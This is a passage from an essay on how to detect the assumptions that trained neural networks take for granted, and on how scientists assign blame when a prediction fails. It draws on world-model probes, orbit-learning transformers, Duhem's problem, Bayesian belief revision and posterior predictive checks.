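| Network | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
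| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Learning to predict the walker's moves made every network more likely to treat sequences with the same final position alike. In Othello, learning to predict moves made every network worse at telling different boards apart, and it did not make the transformer more likely to treat sequences with the same final board alike.

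One explanation is that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves. The walker can make any of the three moves from positions 2, 3 and 4, so a network that has to predict only the next move can ignore the difference between them. The probe supports this explanation. On Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing two boards was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they did not, and every network in both domains scored lower when the states allowed the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, the boards it drew were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves.

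This may also be why the transformer did worst with the walker. A network that carries a running summary has to keep the exact position in it, or it will soon lose track of where the ends of the line are. A transformer can count the moves again at every step and only needs to work out whether the walker is at an end.

The Othello scores are hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks on three ordinary questions about the board. When asked which player has more discs, the transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, against 75% for one that started from random weights. So its training had taught it something useful about the board, although its probe scores were no higher than the other network's.

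The paper combines the two scores into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and reports that the ratio correlates with accuracy on the three questions at 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better to new tasks. But they omit the signs of these correlations. Recalculating them from the published scores gives the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio did worse. The untrained RNN has an extreme ratio of about 23, but the correlations stay negative without it. A network that guesses at random will distinguish states very well, which raises its ratio.

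The scores also depend on how many labelled examples the network receives. For the Othello transformer, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 raised the score for distinguishing boards from 0.36 to 0.85 but lowered the score for respecting them from 0.86 to 0.58. A learner that assumed only the board matters should improve on both scores as it saw more labelled boards. The transformer instead seems to have learned the labels of particular sequences.

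### Changing what the learner takes for granted

Liu and colleagues investigated whether the orbit network failed because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Before training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more similar than those of distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that, even after training, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's representation of its token reached an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit appeared in the network's representation as four blurred clusters. A network cannot calculate a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent positions accurately.

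They therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, and added random noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up when the network continued an orbit. They also varied the context, the number of past positions the network could use. Finally, they searched the activations for weighted sums that gave the force or the measurements of the ellipse:

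| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, so anyone choosing a network by its predictions would have picked one that fit ellipses, as Kepler did. Liu and colleagues suggest that fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating one force after another.

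The force result is less surprising than it looks, though. Rearranging Newton's step formula gives the acceleration as

$$\frac{d^2\vec r}{dt^2} \approx \frac{\vec r(t+\Delta t) - 2\vec r(t) + \vec r(t-\Delta t)}{(\Delta t)^2}.$$

For the circular orbit in the first section, the three positions (0.9801, −0.1987), (1, 0) and (0.9801, 0.1987) give an acceleration of about −0.995 (towards the sun), close to the true value of −1. This estimate is a weighted sum of two past positions and the next one. If a network's activations retain the two positions it received and contain an accurate prediction of the next, someone can calculate the force from them, however the network made the prediction.

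With the short context, the network received only two positions, so it could not use older ones to predict the next. Liu and colleagues had in effect given it the assumption that the recent past is enough, which is true in Newtonian mechanics. The network learned the rest from the data.

According to Vafa and colleagues, Pablo Lemos's team imposed Newton's laws of motion on the architecture of a network in "Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning" (2023), trained it on orbits, and recovered the law of gravitation. The team fixed the constitutive principles in advance and the network learned the empirical law from data, which is close to Friedman's division of Newtonian physics. The experiment shows that the division can work in practice, but not that a network would arrive at it unaided.

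In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating the orbit study. They trained transformers of almost the same size on far fewer orbits (100,000) and then fine-tuned them on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match. The plain network averaged 0.34, the score it would get if every predicted force were about 70 degrees off.

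Another version represented each planet's position relative to its star and was also trained to predict how its internal representation of the planet would change from one moment to the next. It averaged 0.54, and kept its advantage on more elongated orbits and with heavier stars. A different version forecast ordinary orbits best, so here too better forecasts did not mean better forces. The force results come from a single training run of each version, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

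### Information that a network may not use

Being able to decode the force from a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, 2026) demonstrates this with networks that process video of a swinging pendulum. Bao searched their activations for a quantity that, like energy, stayed constant during each swing. In six untrained networks with random weights, the search found quantities whose correlation with the true energy ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. These networks' activations retained enough information about the pendulum's angle and speed for a flexible formula to extract something like its energy.

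Three trained networks gave correlations between 0.967 and 0.975. To test whether the energy-like quantity affected the predictions, Bao had each network continue the video without further input. The quantity began to drift, so Bao adjusted the activations at every step to restore its starting value. This reduced the error in the predicted video by about 3% in all three networks, whereas holding a randomly chosen quantity constant typically raised it by about half. In one network, however, 3 of the 20 random quantities worked better than the energy-like one. Bao tested only one physical system, and the improvement was small, but this kind of experiment can at least show that a quantity affects the predictions.

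Conversely, a network can represent the state of the world well but handle its changes badly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) started with a model that perfectly represented the state of a simulated cart balancing a pole. When they added noise to the model's rule for how the state changes, the state remained perfectly decodable, but an agent that planned with the model did worse. They then tested three well-known systems that learn to control simple machines. Two of them performed their tasks well even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. These results show that a model can predict incorrectly even when its state is decodable or it succeeds at its task.

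*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a network trained on simulated positions and velocities had internal components whose frequencies $f$ matched Kepler's relation between the size of an orbit and how often the planet completes it, $f \propto a^{-3/2}$, where $a$ is half the orbit's longest diameter. The fitted exponent was −1.4991. This is strong evidence that the network's activations contain the regularity. Showing that the network relies on it would require changing those components and checking whether the predictions change as Kepler's relation implies.

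Some researchers look for indirect signs instead. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tests language models that plan how to stack blocks, using problems with up to five more blocks than in training. The rules for moving blocks don't depend on the number of blocks, so success would be some evidence that a model uses the rules.

### Asking a language model for its prior

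The methods so far require the experimenter to propose a world model or a quantity to look for. If the learner is Bayesian, the experimenter can find its prior without guessing it first. De Finetti's theorem recovers the prior from the learner's predictions after every possible run of data, whereas *iterated learning*, which psychologists developed to study people, needs only a long chain of questions. The experimenter starts with any hypothesis, generates data from it, asks the learner which hypothesis produced the data, then generates new data from the answer and repeats the process. If the learner picks each hypothesis with its posterior probability, the frequency of each answer eventually matches its prior probability.

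Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After one head it gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.97, and after one tail 0.69. If we start the chain from the second hypothesis and show one toss each time, the chance that the learner answers "80%" is

$$0.2 \times 0.97 + 0.8 \times 0.69 \approx 0.75$$

after the first round, 0.87 after the second and 0.90 after the third, where it stays. The method works because a hypothesis drawn from the prior, followed by data and then by a draw from the posterior, gives back the prior.

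Zhu and Griffiths applied iterated learning to the language model GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). They ran 100 chains, with questions about the strength of causes, proportions and everyday quantities. They put each round's data in the prompt and did not change the model's weights, which avoids the worry that the experiment itself teaches the network something.

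Iterated learning assumes that the model's answers are draws from a Bayesian posterior. In the coin example, a learner that always named the more probable hypothesis would answer "80%" after either result. An experimenter would then infer from the chain that the learner's prior probability for that hypothesis is 1, when it is really 0.9. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) distinguishes random from deterministic ways of answering and looks for a way to tell which one a language model uses. Iterated learning also takes for granted that the learner assigns the same likelihoods to the hypotheses as the experimenter does when generating the data, and these likelihoods are one of the places where framework assumptions are most likely to be.

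One could also ask a language model for its prior, but the answer may not match the prior it uses. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a way to check this for simple predictive tasks, which is to estimate a prior from the model's predictions and compare it with the prior it gives when asked.

### Putting a known prior into a network

Researchers can use training data to give a network a known prior instead of searching for an unknown one. Suppose they repeatedly draw a coin's chance of heads from a Beta(10,10) prior, toss the coin once, and train a network to predict the next toss. Averaged over all these coins, the best prediction after one head is a 0.524 chance of another, the same as a Bayesian learner with that prior would give. A network that learns to minimize average error will therefore behave as if it had the prior, although nobody coded it in.

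In "Modeling Rapid Language Learning by Distilling Bayesian Priors into Artificial Neural Networks" (2025), R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths drew many artificial languages from an explicit prior and adjusted a network's initial weights until the network could learn any of these languages with a little training. It could then learn new artificial languages from few examples, much as a Bayesian model can, and parts of English syntax from ordinary sentences.

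This shows that a network's weights can carry a prior that someone has specified. The network may not follow that prior on tasks unlike those in the distillation, because the training rewards agreement with the Bayesian model only on the tasks it includes. Further training can also change the weights, so the distilled prior may not constrain what the network eventually learns. Such networks could still help to check the other methods. If an inductive bias probe failed to find an assumption that a network was known to have, the error would be in the probe.

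A similar check is possible with *tabular foundation models*, networks that fill in missing entries in tables of data. Most are trained on artificial tables in which every variable includes random noise, so they should treat all data as noisy. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these networks on tables calculated from 316 physical equations. Three of them produced ranges that should contain the right answer 80% of the time. The ranges did so on noisy tables but were too wide on tables without noise, where two networks' ranges contained the right answer almost every time when given 200 or more examples.

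The networks' ranges narrowed as examples accumulated, but more slowly than the errors shrank. Tenachi and colleagues note that a prior with noise in every mechanism would explain this. But they add that the third network was trained with the same kind of noise and showed only a mild effect, so part of the cause may be how the networks produce their ranges.

The experiments showed no sign of another assumption that physicists routinely make, that the units of physical quantities restrict the laws that can connect them. For example, the only way to get a time from a pendulum's length and the acceleration due to gravity $g$ is to multiply $\sqrt{\text{length}/g}$ by a number. A learner that used this restriction would find such problems easier than the number of columns in the table suggests. For all four networks, difficulty followed the number of columns. The networks receive only numbers,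 so they could not read the units from the table, and their training included no physical laws.

### Is a bias of this kind functionally prior?

A bias is functionally prior to a claim only if every available test of the claim relies on that bias. Suppose the claim is that the lamp is on after "right, left", and a learner with perfect scores on the probe has not seen a label for that sequence. A label for "stay, stay", which ends at the same position, determines the learner's prediction for "right, left", and labels for sequences that end elsewhere do not affect it. All the learner's evidence for the claim therefore depends on treating the final position as what matters. With perfect scores, the bias would meet the definition for predictions about untried sequences, as the assumptions about the three switches did.

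The actual scores are harder to interpret. The R-IB of 0.48 for the walker is an average over pairs of sequences, so it could mean that the transformer relies on the final position for some sequences and ignores it for others, or that it relies slightly on it in every case. Only the first would be functional priority, and it would apply only to some claims.

Even a perfect score would not show whether a learner strictly assumes that only position matters or merely prefers that hypothesis, because every data set in the probe agrees with the proposed world model. If someone labeled "stay, stay" as on and "right, left" as off, a learner with the strict assumption would have to treat one of the labels as an error, while a learner with the preference could drop the hypothesis.

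The probe also doesn't show what inside the network produces the bias. A network might group sequences by final position because it uses a representation of position, or because many separate mechanisms happen to have that result. Bao's method suggests a test in which an experimenter could alter the activations that encode the walker's position while the network learns about the lamp. If a label for "stay, stay" then affected the prediction for whatever sequence matched the altered activations, that representation would be determining which sequences count as evidence about which others.

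For now, the clearest functionally prior assumptions in trained networks are those that researchers built in. The network that Liu and colleagues restricted to two positions cannot use older ones. Lemos and colleagues' network could learn about gravity only through the laws of motion. Both assumptions are part of the architecture, so training on more orbits cannot change them.

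## Which assumption to blame when a prediction fails

Suppose the network that Lemos's team built on Newton's laws of motion mispredicted a planet's position. The law of gravitation it had learned might be inaccurate, an unseen body might have pulled on the planet, or the laws of motion might be false. We could not tell which from the wrong prediction alone. Physicists face the same difficulty, which philosophers call *Duhem's problem*.

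### What a failed prediction refutes

As Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a physicist never derives a prediction from a single hypothesis. She also uses other theories, including those that explain her instruments. If a hypothesis $H$ and an auxiliary assumption $A$ together imply an observation $O$, and $O$ does not occur, then logic gives only

$$\text{not-}(H \wedge A).$$

At least one of the two is false, but both might be.

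One of Duhem's examples concerns F. E. Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. Otto Wiener predicted that if Neumann was right, two overlapping beams should produce alternating dark and light bands. He found none and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by assuming that brightness depends on potential energy instead.

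Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since an astronomer who distrusts her telescope can point it at stars whose positions she already knows. That test also relies on auxiliary assumptions, but they need not be the ones in doubt.

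Ivanova (2021) explains in *Duhem and Holism* that Duhem thought no rule could settle whether scientists should give up the theory or an auxiliary assumption, so in the end they have to rely on intuition. Quine later extended the problem from physics to all of a person's beliefs.

### Uranus and Mercury

By the 1840s Uranus was up to about two arcminutes away from where Newton's theory put it. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England both kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every large body in the solar system. Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle looked for it from Berlin and found Neptune within one degree of that position.

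Le Verrier then tried the same thing with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the sun moves slowly round the sun, and in 1859 he reported that it moved faster than Newton's theory allowed. He suggested that an unseen planet or group of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit was responsible. Several observers thought they had seen the planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra motion, about 43 arcseconds a century, without any unseen matter.

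The same response was right in one case and wrong in the other. Le Verrier could not have known this from the failed predictions alone, and his success with Uranus gave him a good reason to try again. Astronomers first told the cases apart by looking for each planet with a telescope. Failing to find Vulcan still did not refute Newton's theory, because the unseen matter might have been something else, such as the dust Hugo von Seeliger proposed in 1906.

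### Dividing the blame with Bayes' rule

Bayesians ask how much the probability of each assumption should fall, rather than which assumption is false. Suppose an astronomer gives a framework $H$ a probability of 0.9 and an auxiliary $A$ a probability of 0.6, and treats them as independent. Together they rule out a result that she then observes. Beforehand, she thought the result had a probability of 0.01 if exactly one of them was true and 0.02 if neither was.

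| $H$ | $A$ | Probability before | Probability of the result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.0036 | 0.72 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.12 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.16 |

The probability of $H$ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and that of $A$ falls from 0.6 to 0.12. The auxiliary gets most of the blame because, given her prior beliefs, the most likely way for the prediction to fail was for $A$ to be false and $H$ true.

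In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, Dorling (1982) applies this method to a real case he first analysed in 1979. Astronomers had found that the moon's motion was slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have derived this from Newton's theory, and scientists regarded the derivation as a triumph. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant that the same observations disagreed with the theory, but scientists treated the disagreement as a minor embarrassment.

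They blamed the auxiliary assumption that neither tidal friction nor anything else was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. If the Earth turns more slowly, each day is longer, and the moon seems to travel farther in a day. Dorling gives Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, as in the table above. The theory's probability falls only to 0.897, while the auxiliary's falls to 0.003.

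Newton's theory keeps almost all its probability because its rivals did no better. Dorling estimates that a scientist of the time, supposing Newton's theory was false, would have seen only about a 2% chance that the true theory could produce an effect of roughly the right size. A result that the rivals also fail to explain gives little reason to prefer them.

Dorling shows that the least probable assumption does not always take most of the blame. The next table gives the final probabilities of $H$ and $A$ for two sets of starting probabilities. The middle column uses his estimate for the moon. In the last column, every rival to $H$ predicts the result if $A$ is true.

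| Starting probabilities of $H$ and $A$ | Few rivals predict the result | Every rival predicts the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.897 and 0.003 | 0.78 and 0.13 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.56 and 0.07 | 0.13 and 0.78 |

In the bottom row, the theory starts out less probable than the auxiliary. If few rivals predict the result, the auxiliary still gets almost all the blame, but if all of them do, the theory gets most of it. Dorling thinks this is why a similar defence works badly for Karl Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Many plausible rival theories predicted they would rise.

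### Does the result say more than "wrong"?

Michael Strevens proposed a simpler method in "The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses" (2001). He considered cases in which an observation affects the probability of $H$ only by showing that $H$ and $A$ are not both true. If they are independent to begin with, then

$$P(H \mid \text{not-}(H \wedge A)) = \frac{P(H)\,(1 - P(A))}{1 - P(H)\,P(A)}.$$

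With 0.9 and 0.6, this is 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, which matches the last column of the table. The formula is attractive because it doesn't require estimating how well the rivals explain the result, which is especially hard if some of the rivals are theories nobody has thought of yet.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks and leaves out too much of the problem. The case of the moon's motion supports their objection. If a scientist had started with a probability of 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, Strevens's formula would have lowered the theory's probability to 0.13, even though hardly any rival theory explained the motion either. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares Strevens's Bayesian model with Dorling's and also favors Dorling's.

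A failed prediction can even make a theory more probable, if the actual result is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Uranus strayed just as it would if a more distant planet were pulling on it. If the result in the astronomer's first table has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01 when $H$ is true and $A$ is false, the probability of $H$ rises from 0.9 to 0.93, even though the prediction she derived from $H$ and $A$ was wrong.

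Dorling's example is the Einstein–de Haas experiment, which tested whether magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. By his account, the measured effect differed from the prediction by a factor of two, and no one could find out why. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the currents, because an effect near that size would have been extremely unlikely without them.

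He uses the same reasoning to explain how astronomers treated the measurements from the 1919 eclipse. Two telescopes at Sobral in Brazil gave conflicting results. The smaller one's agreed with Einstein's prediction and the larger one's with Newton's. The astronomers rejected the results from the larger telescope. Heat could have distorted its mirror and moved the images from Einstein's positions towards Newton's, and it was very hard to think of a fault in the smaller telescope that would have had the opposite effect. They had no direct evidence at the time that the mirror had distorted.

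Dorling chose all these probabilities himself, long after the events. He argues that his conclusions hold for a wide range of values, and for the moon they do. But they show only that scientists with such beliefs could reasonably blame the auxiliary. Astronomers needed another test to show that the auxiliary was false. If the Earth's rotation is irregular, other bodies timed by it should show matching irregularities. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones found these in the apparent motions of the sun, Mercury and Venus.

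### Repeated failures and Lakatos's hard core

Repeated failures make $H$ less probable, even if an astronomer can blame a different auxiliary each time. Suppose three predictions fail, starting with the one in the first table. Each relies on $H$ and on a new auxiliary with a probability of 0.6, and the probabilities of the results are the same each time. The probability of $H$ falls from 0.9 to 0.72, then to 0.42 and then to 0.17. Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of $H$ by 2/7, because the result has a probability of 0.004 if $H$ is true and 0.014 if it is false.

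How quickly this happens depends on how well the rival theories do. With Dorling's figures for the moon, a failure multiplies the odds on Newton's theory by only 100/103. If the rivals did just as badly every time, it would take 75 failures to lower the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to below 0.5.

Successful predictions also change the probability of $H$. Suppose that, after the three failures, $H$ and another new auxiliary correctly predict a precise result, which had a probability of 1 if both were true and 0.01 otherwise. The probability of $H$ then rises from 0.17 to 0.93. Newton's theory had made many precise predictions elsewhere, which may be partly why physicists were patient with it over Mercury.

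Imre Lakatos explained this patience differently. He divided a research programme into a *hard core*, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists in the programme agree to blame the belt for any failed prediction. Lakatos called a programme progressive if changes to the belt lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. Blaming an unseen planet for the behaviour of Uranus was progressive because it led to the discovery of Neptune. Proposing the planet Vulcan also led to a new prediction, but that prediction was false.

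For Lakatos, the hard core is safe because scientists have decided to protect it. The Bayesian account requires no such decision, and enough failures can overcome even a high starting probability. Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, notes that Lakatos conceded that scientists can defend any hard core progressively. If so, the fact that a programme is progressive does not show that its scientists were right to blame the protective belt. The Bayesians Colin Howson and Peter Urbach claimed that Bayes' theorem answers the questions Lakatos left open. The theorem does give a reason to protect some theories and not others, but only to someone who already has the necessary probabilities.

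### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

Logicians have also studied which beliefs to give up when they conflict, without using probabilities. The best-known formal system of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Two of them had previously worked on changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*.

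*Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1988) developed this approach, in which a reasoner ranks her beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up. When she has to choose between two beliefs, she keeps the higher-ranked, or more entrenched, one. The ranking must follow certain rules. For example, if one belief implies another, the second must rank at least as high as the first, because she can't give up the second and keep the first. "$H$ and $A$" must rank the same as the lower-ranked of $H$ and $A$, because giving up either one is enough to give up the combination.

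The second rule shows that entrenchment differs from probability. If $H$ and $A$ are independent, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the probability that both are true is 0.54, lower than the probability of either alone.

The rules leave the reasoner a lot of freedom. Logic doesn't require an astronomer to rank Newton's theory above the assumption that there are no unseen planets. *Belief Revision* raises the possibility that such rankings merely reflect personal preferences.

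It may seem that she could settle the matter once by ranking all her theories above all her auxiliaries. But the right choice can depend on what she observes, as Dorling's examples show, and the formal system allows for this. It follows from the rules that after learning a result $d$ she should keep $H$ exactly when

$$(d \to \text{not-}H) \;<\; (d \to H),$$

where $<$ means "is less entrenched than". In other words, she must be more reluctant to give up "if this result occurs, $H$ is true" than "if this result occurs, $H$ is false". To use the ranking on Mercury, then, she must already have decided whether an orbit that turns 43 arcseconds a century too fast would count against Newton's theory. The ranking keeps her decisions consistent with one another, but Duhem wanted to know how to make them.

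### Priority or only confidence?

None of these accounts gives $H$ special treatment for being presupposed by other tests. Swapping the starting probabilities in the first table, so that $H$ starts at 0.6 and $A$ at 0.9, also swaps the results, with $H$ ending at 0.12 and $A$ at 0.72. $H$ was protected by its high starting probability, which would have protected an ordinary factual claim equally well.

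An assumption's role in testing can still affect its probability over time. In the example of repeated failures, $H$ helped to produce every prediction, whereas each auxiliary helped with only one. An assumption in this position gets some of the blame for every failure and some of the credit for every success, so if the predictions mostly succeed, it will become very probable. That would explain why people are so often most confident about functionally prior assumptions. But this confidence comes from the record of success, and Friedman's example of Newton showed that an assumption can be functionally prior without such a record.

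Constitutive principles raise a further difficulty, because one may be needed to say what the failed prediction was. Duhem held that instrument readings would have no meaning without the theories behind the instruments. Something similar is true of Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds, which nobody can read off a telescope. Seen from the Earth, the closest point of Mercury's orbit moves by about 5,600 arcseconds a century. About 5,025 of these come from a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis, which shifts the line from which astronomers measure. By Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 more:

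$$5600 - 5025 - 532 = 43.$$

An astronomer who gave up the laws of motion without replacing them could not calculate the 532 arcseconds. She would still have her records of where Mercury was and when, but she could no longer say that its orbit was turning 43 arcseconds too fast. She also could not fill in the rows of the Bayesian table where the laws of motion are false until she had a rival to them.

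The AGM system avoids this difficulty by assuming that sentences keep their meaning whatever else the reasoner gives up. She can give up the laws of motion and still believe "Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century faster than the other planets can explain". This assumption makes sense when she gives up an ordinary auxiliary hypothesis, such as the absence of dust near the sun, but without the laws of motion she no longer has any way to check the sentence about Mercury.

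Einstein could adopt the figure of 43 arcseconds because general relativity gives almost the same value as Newton's theory for the effect of the other planets' pull. If a rival theory had put that effect at 575 arcseconds instead of 532, its supporters would have had no discrepancy to explain.

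## What to do when no available hypothesis fits

The astronomer who divided the blame between a framework and an auxiliary had the true explanation among her hypotheses. Sometimes all of a learner's hypotheses are false, as when an astronomer considers only circular and elliptical orbits for a planet that is spiralling slowly into the sun. Statisticians call this *misspecification*. Bayes' rule still returns probabilities that add up to 1, so the learner needs another way to find out that something is wrong.

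### Settling on the least bad hypothesis

Which hypothesis wins depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. If each outcome $x$ really has probability $q(x)$, the divergence of a hypothesis $h$ from the truth is

$$D(q\,\|\,h) = \sum_x q(x)\,\ln\frac{q(x)}{P(x \mid h)}.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions match exactly and positive otherwise. Take a fair coin and a learner who believes that its chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.7. The divergences are

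$$\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.4} + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 0.020, \qquad \tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.7} + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.3} \approx 0.087.$$

Each toss adds, on average, the difference of 0.067 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.4. If the odds start even, they reach about 790 to 1 after 50 heads in 100 tosses. The learner is then nearly certain of a false hypothesis, and further tosses will usually make her more certain.

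Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove a general version of this for independent observations from a single source. The posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses close to that one and the hypothesis space is not too complex. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that some such further condition is needed, even if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) describes simulations in which the posterior settled on a mixture of hypotheses that came closer to the truth than any single one.

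If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle on one. Suppose the learner considers only two values, 0.3 and 0.7, for the fair coin's probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds on 0.7 are (7/3)¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁶ to 1. If the numbers of heads and tails later become equal, the odds return to even, and they may then come to favour 0.3 just as strongly.

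Misspecification can also be harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem covers a learner who fits a curve assuming Gaussian measurement errors. She can still find the right curve if the errors follow another distribution. But Gelman and Shalizi (2010) warn in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that the closest hypothesis may give wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even give the best predictions.

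### A hundred alternating tosses

A coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 100 tosses. The learner assumes that the tosses are independent, with the same unknown chance $p$ of heads each time, and starts with a flat prior. After seeing 50 heads and 50 tails, she is about 96% sure that $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. She gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, although most people who saw the record would bet on heads.

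Nothing in her posterior indicates a problem, because she would have exactly the same posterior after 50 heads in any other order. The theorem for independent observations doesn't cover this coin, but Gelman and Shalizi report that Shalizi proved a similar one in 2009 for observations that depend on each other. If $D(h)$ is now the average divergence per observation and $D_{\min}$ is the smallest value that any available hypothesis achieves, then after $n$ observations the posterior is roughly proportional to

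$$P(h)\,e^{-n\,(D(h) - D_{\min})}.$$

For the alternating coin, the closest value of $p$ is 0.5, and its divergence, $D_{\min}$, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per toss. This is more than thirty times the divergence of $p = 0.4$ from a fair coin. But the posterior depends only on how much worse each hypothesis fits than the best one, so the size of $D_{\min}$ does not affect it. Kruschke (2013) writes in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* that the posterior shows only which values are "less bad" than the others.

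The probability of the whole record doesn't help either. It is tiny, about 10⁻³¹, but so is the probability of any other particular record with 50 heads. The learner has to look at some feature of the record that the model makes predictions about. She could count the *switches*, the tosses that differ from the one before:

1. Draw a value of $p$ from the posterior.
2. Simulate 100 independent tosses with that value.
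3. Count the switches.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the results with the number in the actual record.

The simulations will give about 50 switches on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual record has 99, about ten standard deviations above that average.

This procedure is a *posterior predictive check*, which *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021) describes as the most commonly used check of its kind. In 1980, George Box proposed simulating from the prior instead, which tests whether the data are surprising given what the learner believed beforehand. Suppose she believed a coin was close to fair, with a Beta(50,50) prior, and then saw 90 heads in 100 tosses. Her posterior settles near 0.7, a value that neither her prior nor the tosses support. Before the tosses she would have expected 50 heads, give or take about 7, so Box's check detects the conflict between her prior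 and the data.

Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov separated these two kinds of failure in "Checking for Prior-Data Conflict" (2006). If the tosses are independent, the number of heads contains all the record's information about $p$. The order of the heads and tails therefore tests the assumption of independence without relying on any prior. If the order looks unremarkable, the learner can then use the number of heads to test her prior. The alternating coin fails the first test, while the coin with 90 heads may pass it and fail the second. In a model this simple, the learner can therefore check whether the likelihoods or the prior is at fault.

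Gelman and Shalizi give an example in which a check changed a study's conclusion. Gelman and Gary King wanted to know how redrawing legislative districts affects partisan bias, the advantage a party has beyond what its votes would normally give it. They began with the usual assumption that redrawing shifts the bias by the same amount whatever it was before. On a graph of bias after against bias before, this gives two parallel lines, one for states that redrew their districts and one for states that didn't. But the data for states that didn't redraw their districts followed a much steeper line. When Gelman and King allowed the slopes to differ, they found that redrawing mainly reduced bias towards either party, which their first model could not have shown because it could only show which party gained.

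### Does a check need a suspicion?

If a coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 flips, a model that treats the flips as independent and fair will still predict the number of heads correctly. The analyst would have to count the switches between heads and tails to find the error. Gelman and Shalizi recommend choosing tests that are sensitive to the particular errors that would undermine particular conclusions, so it seems the analyst must already suspect what is wrong.

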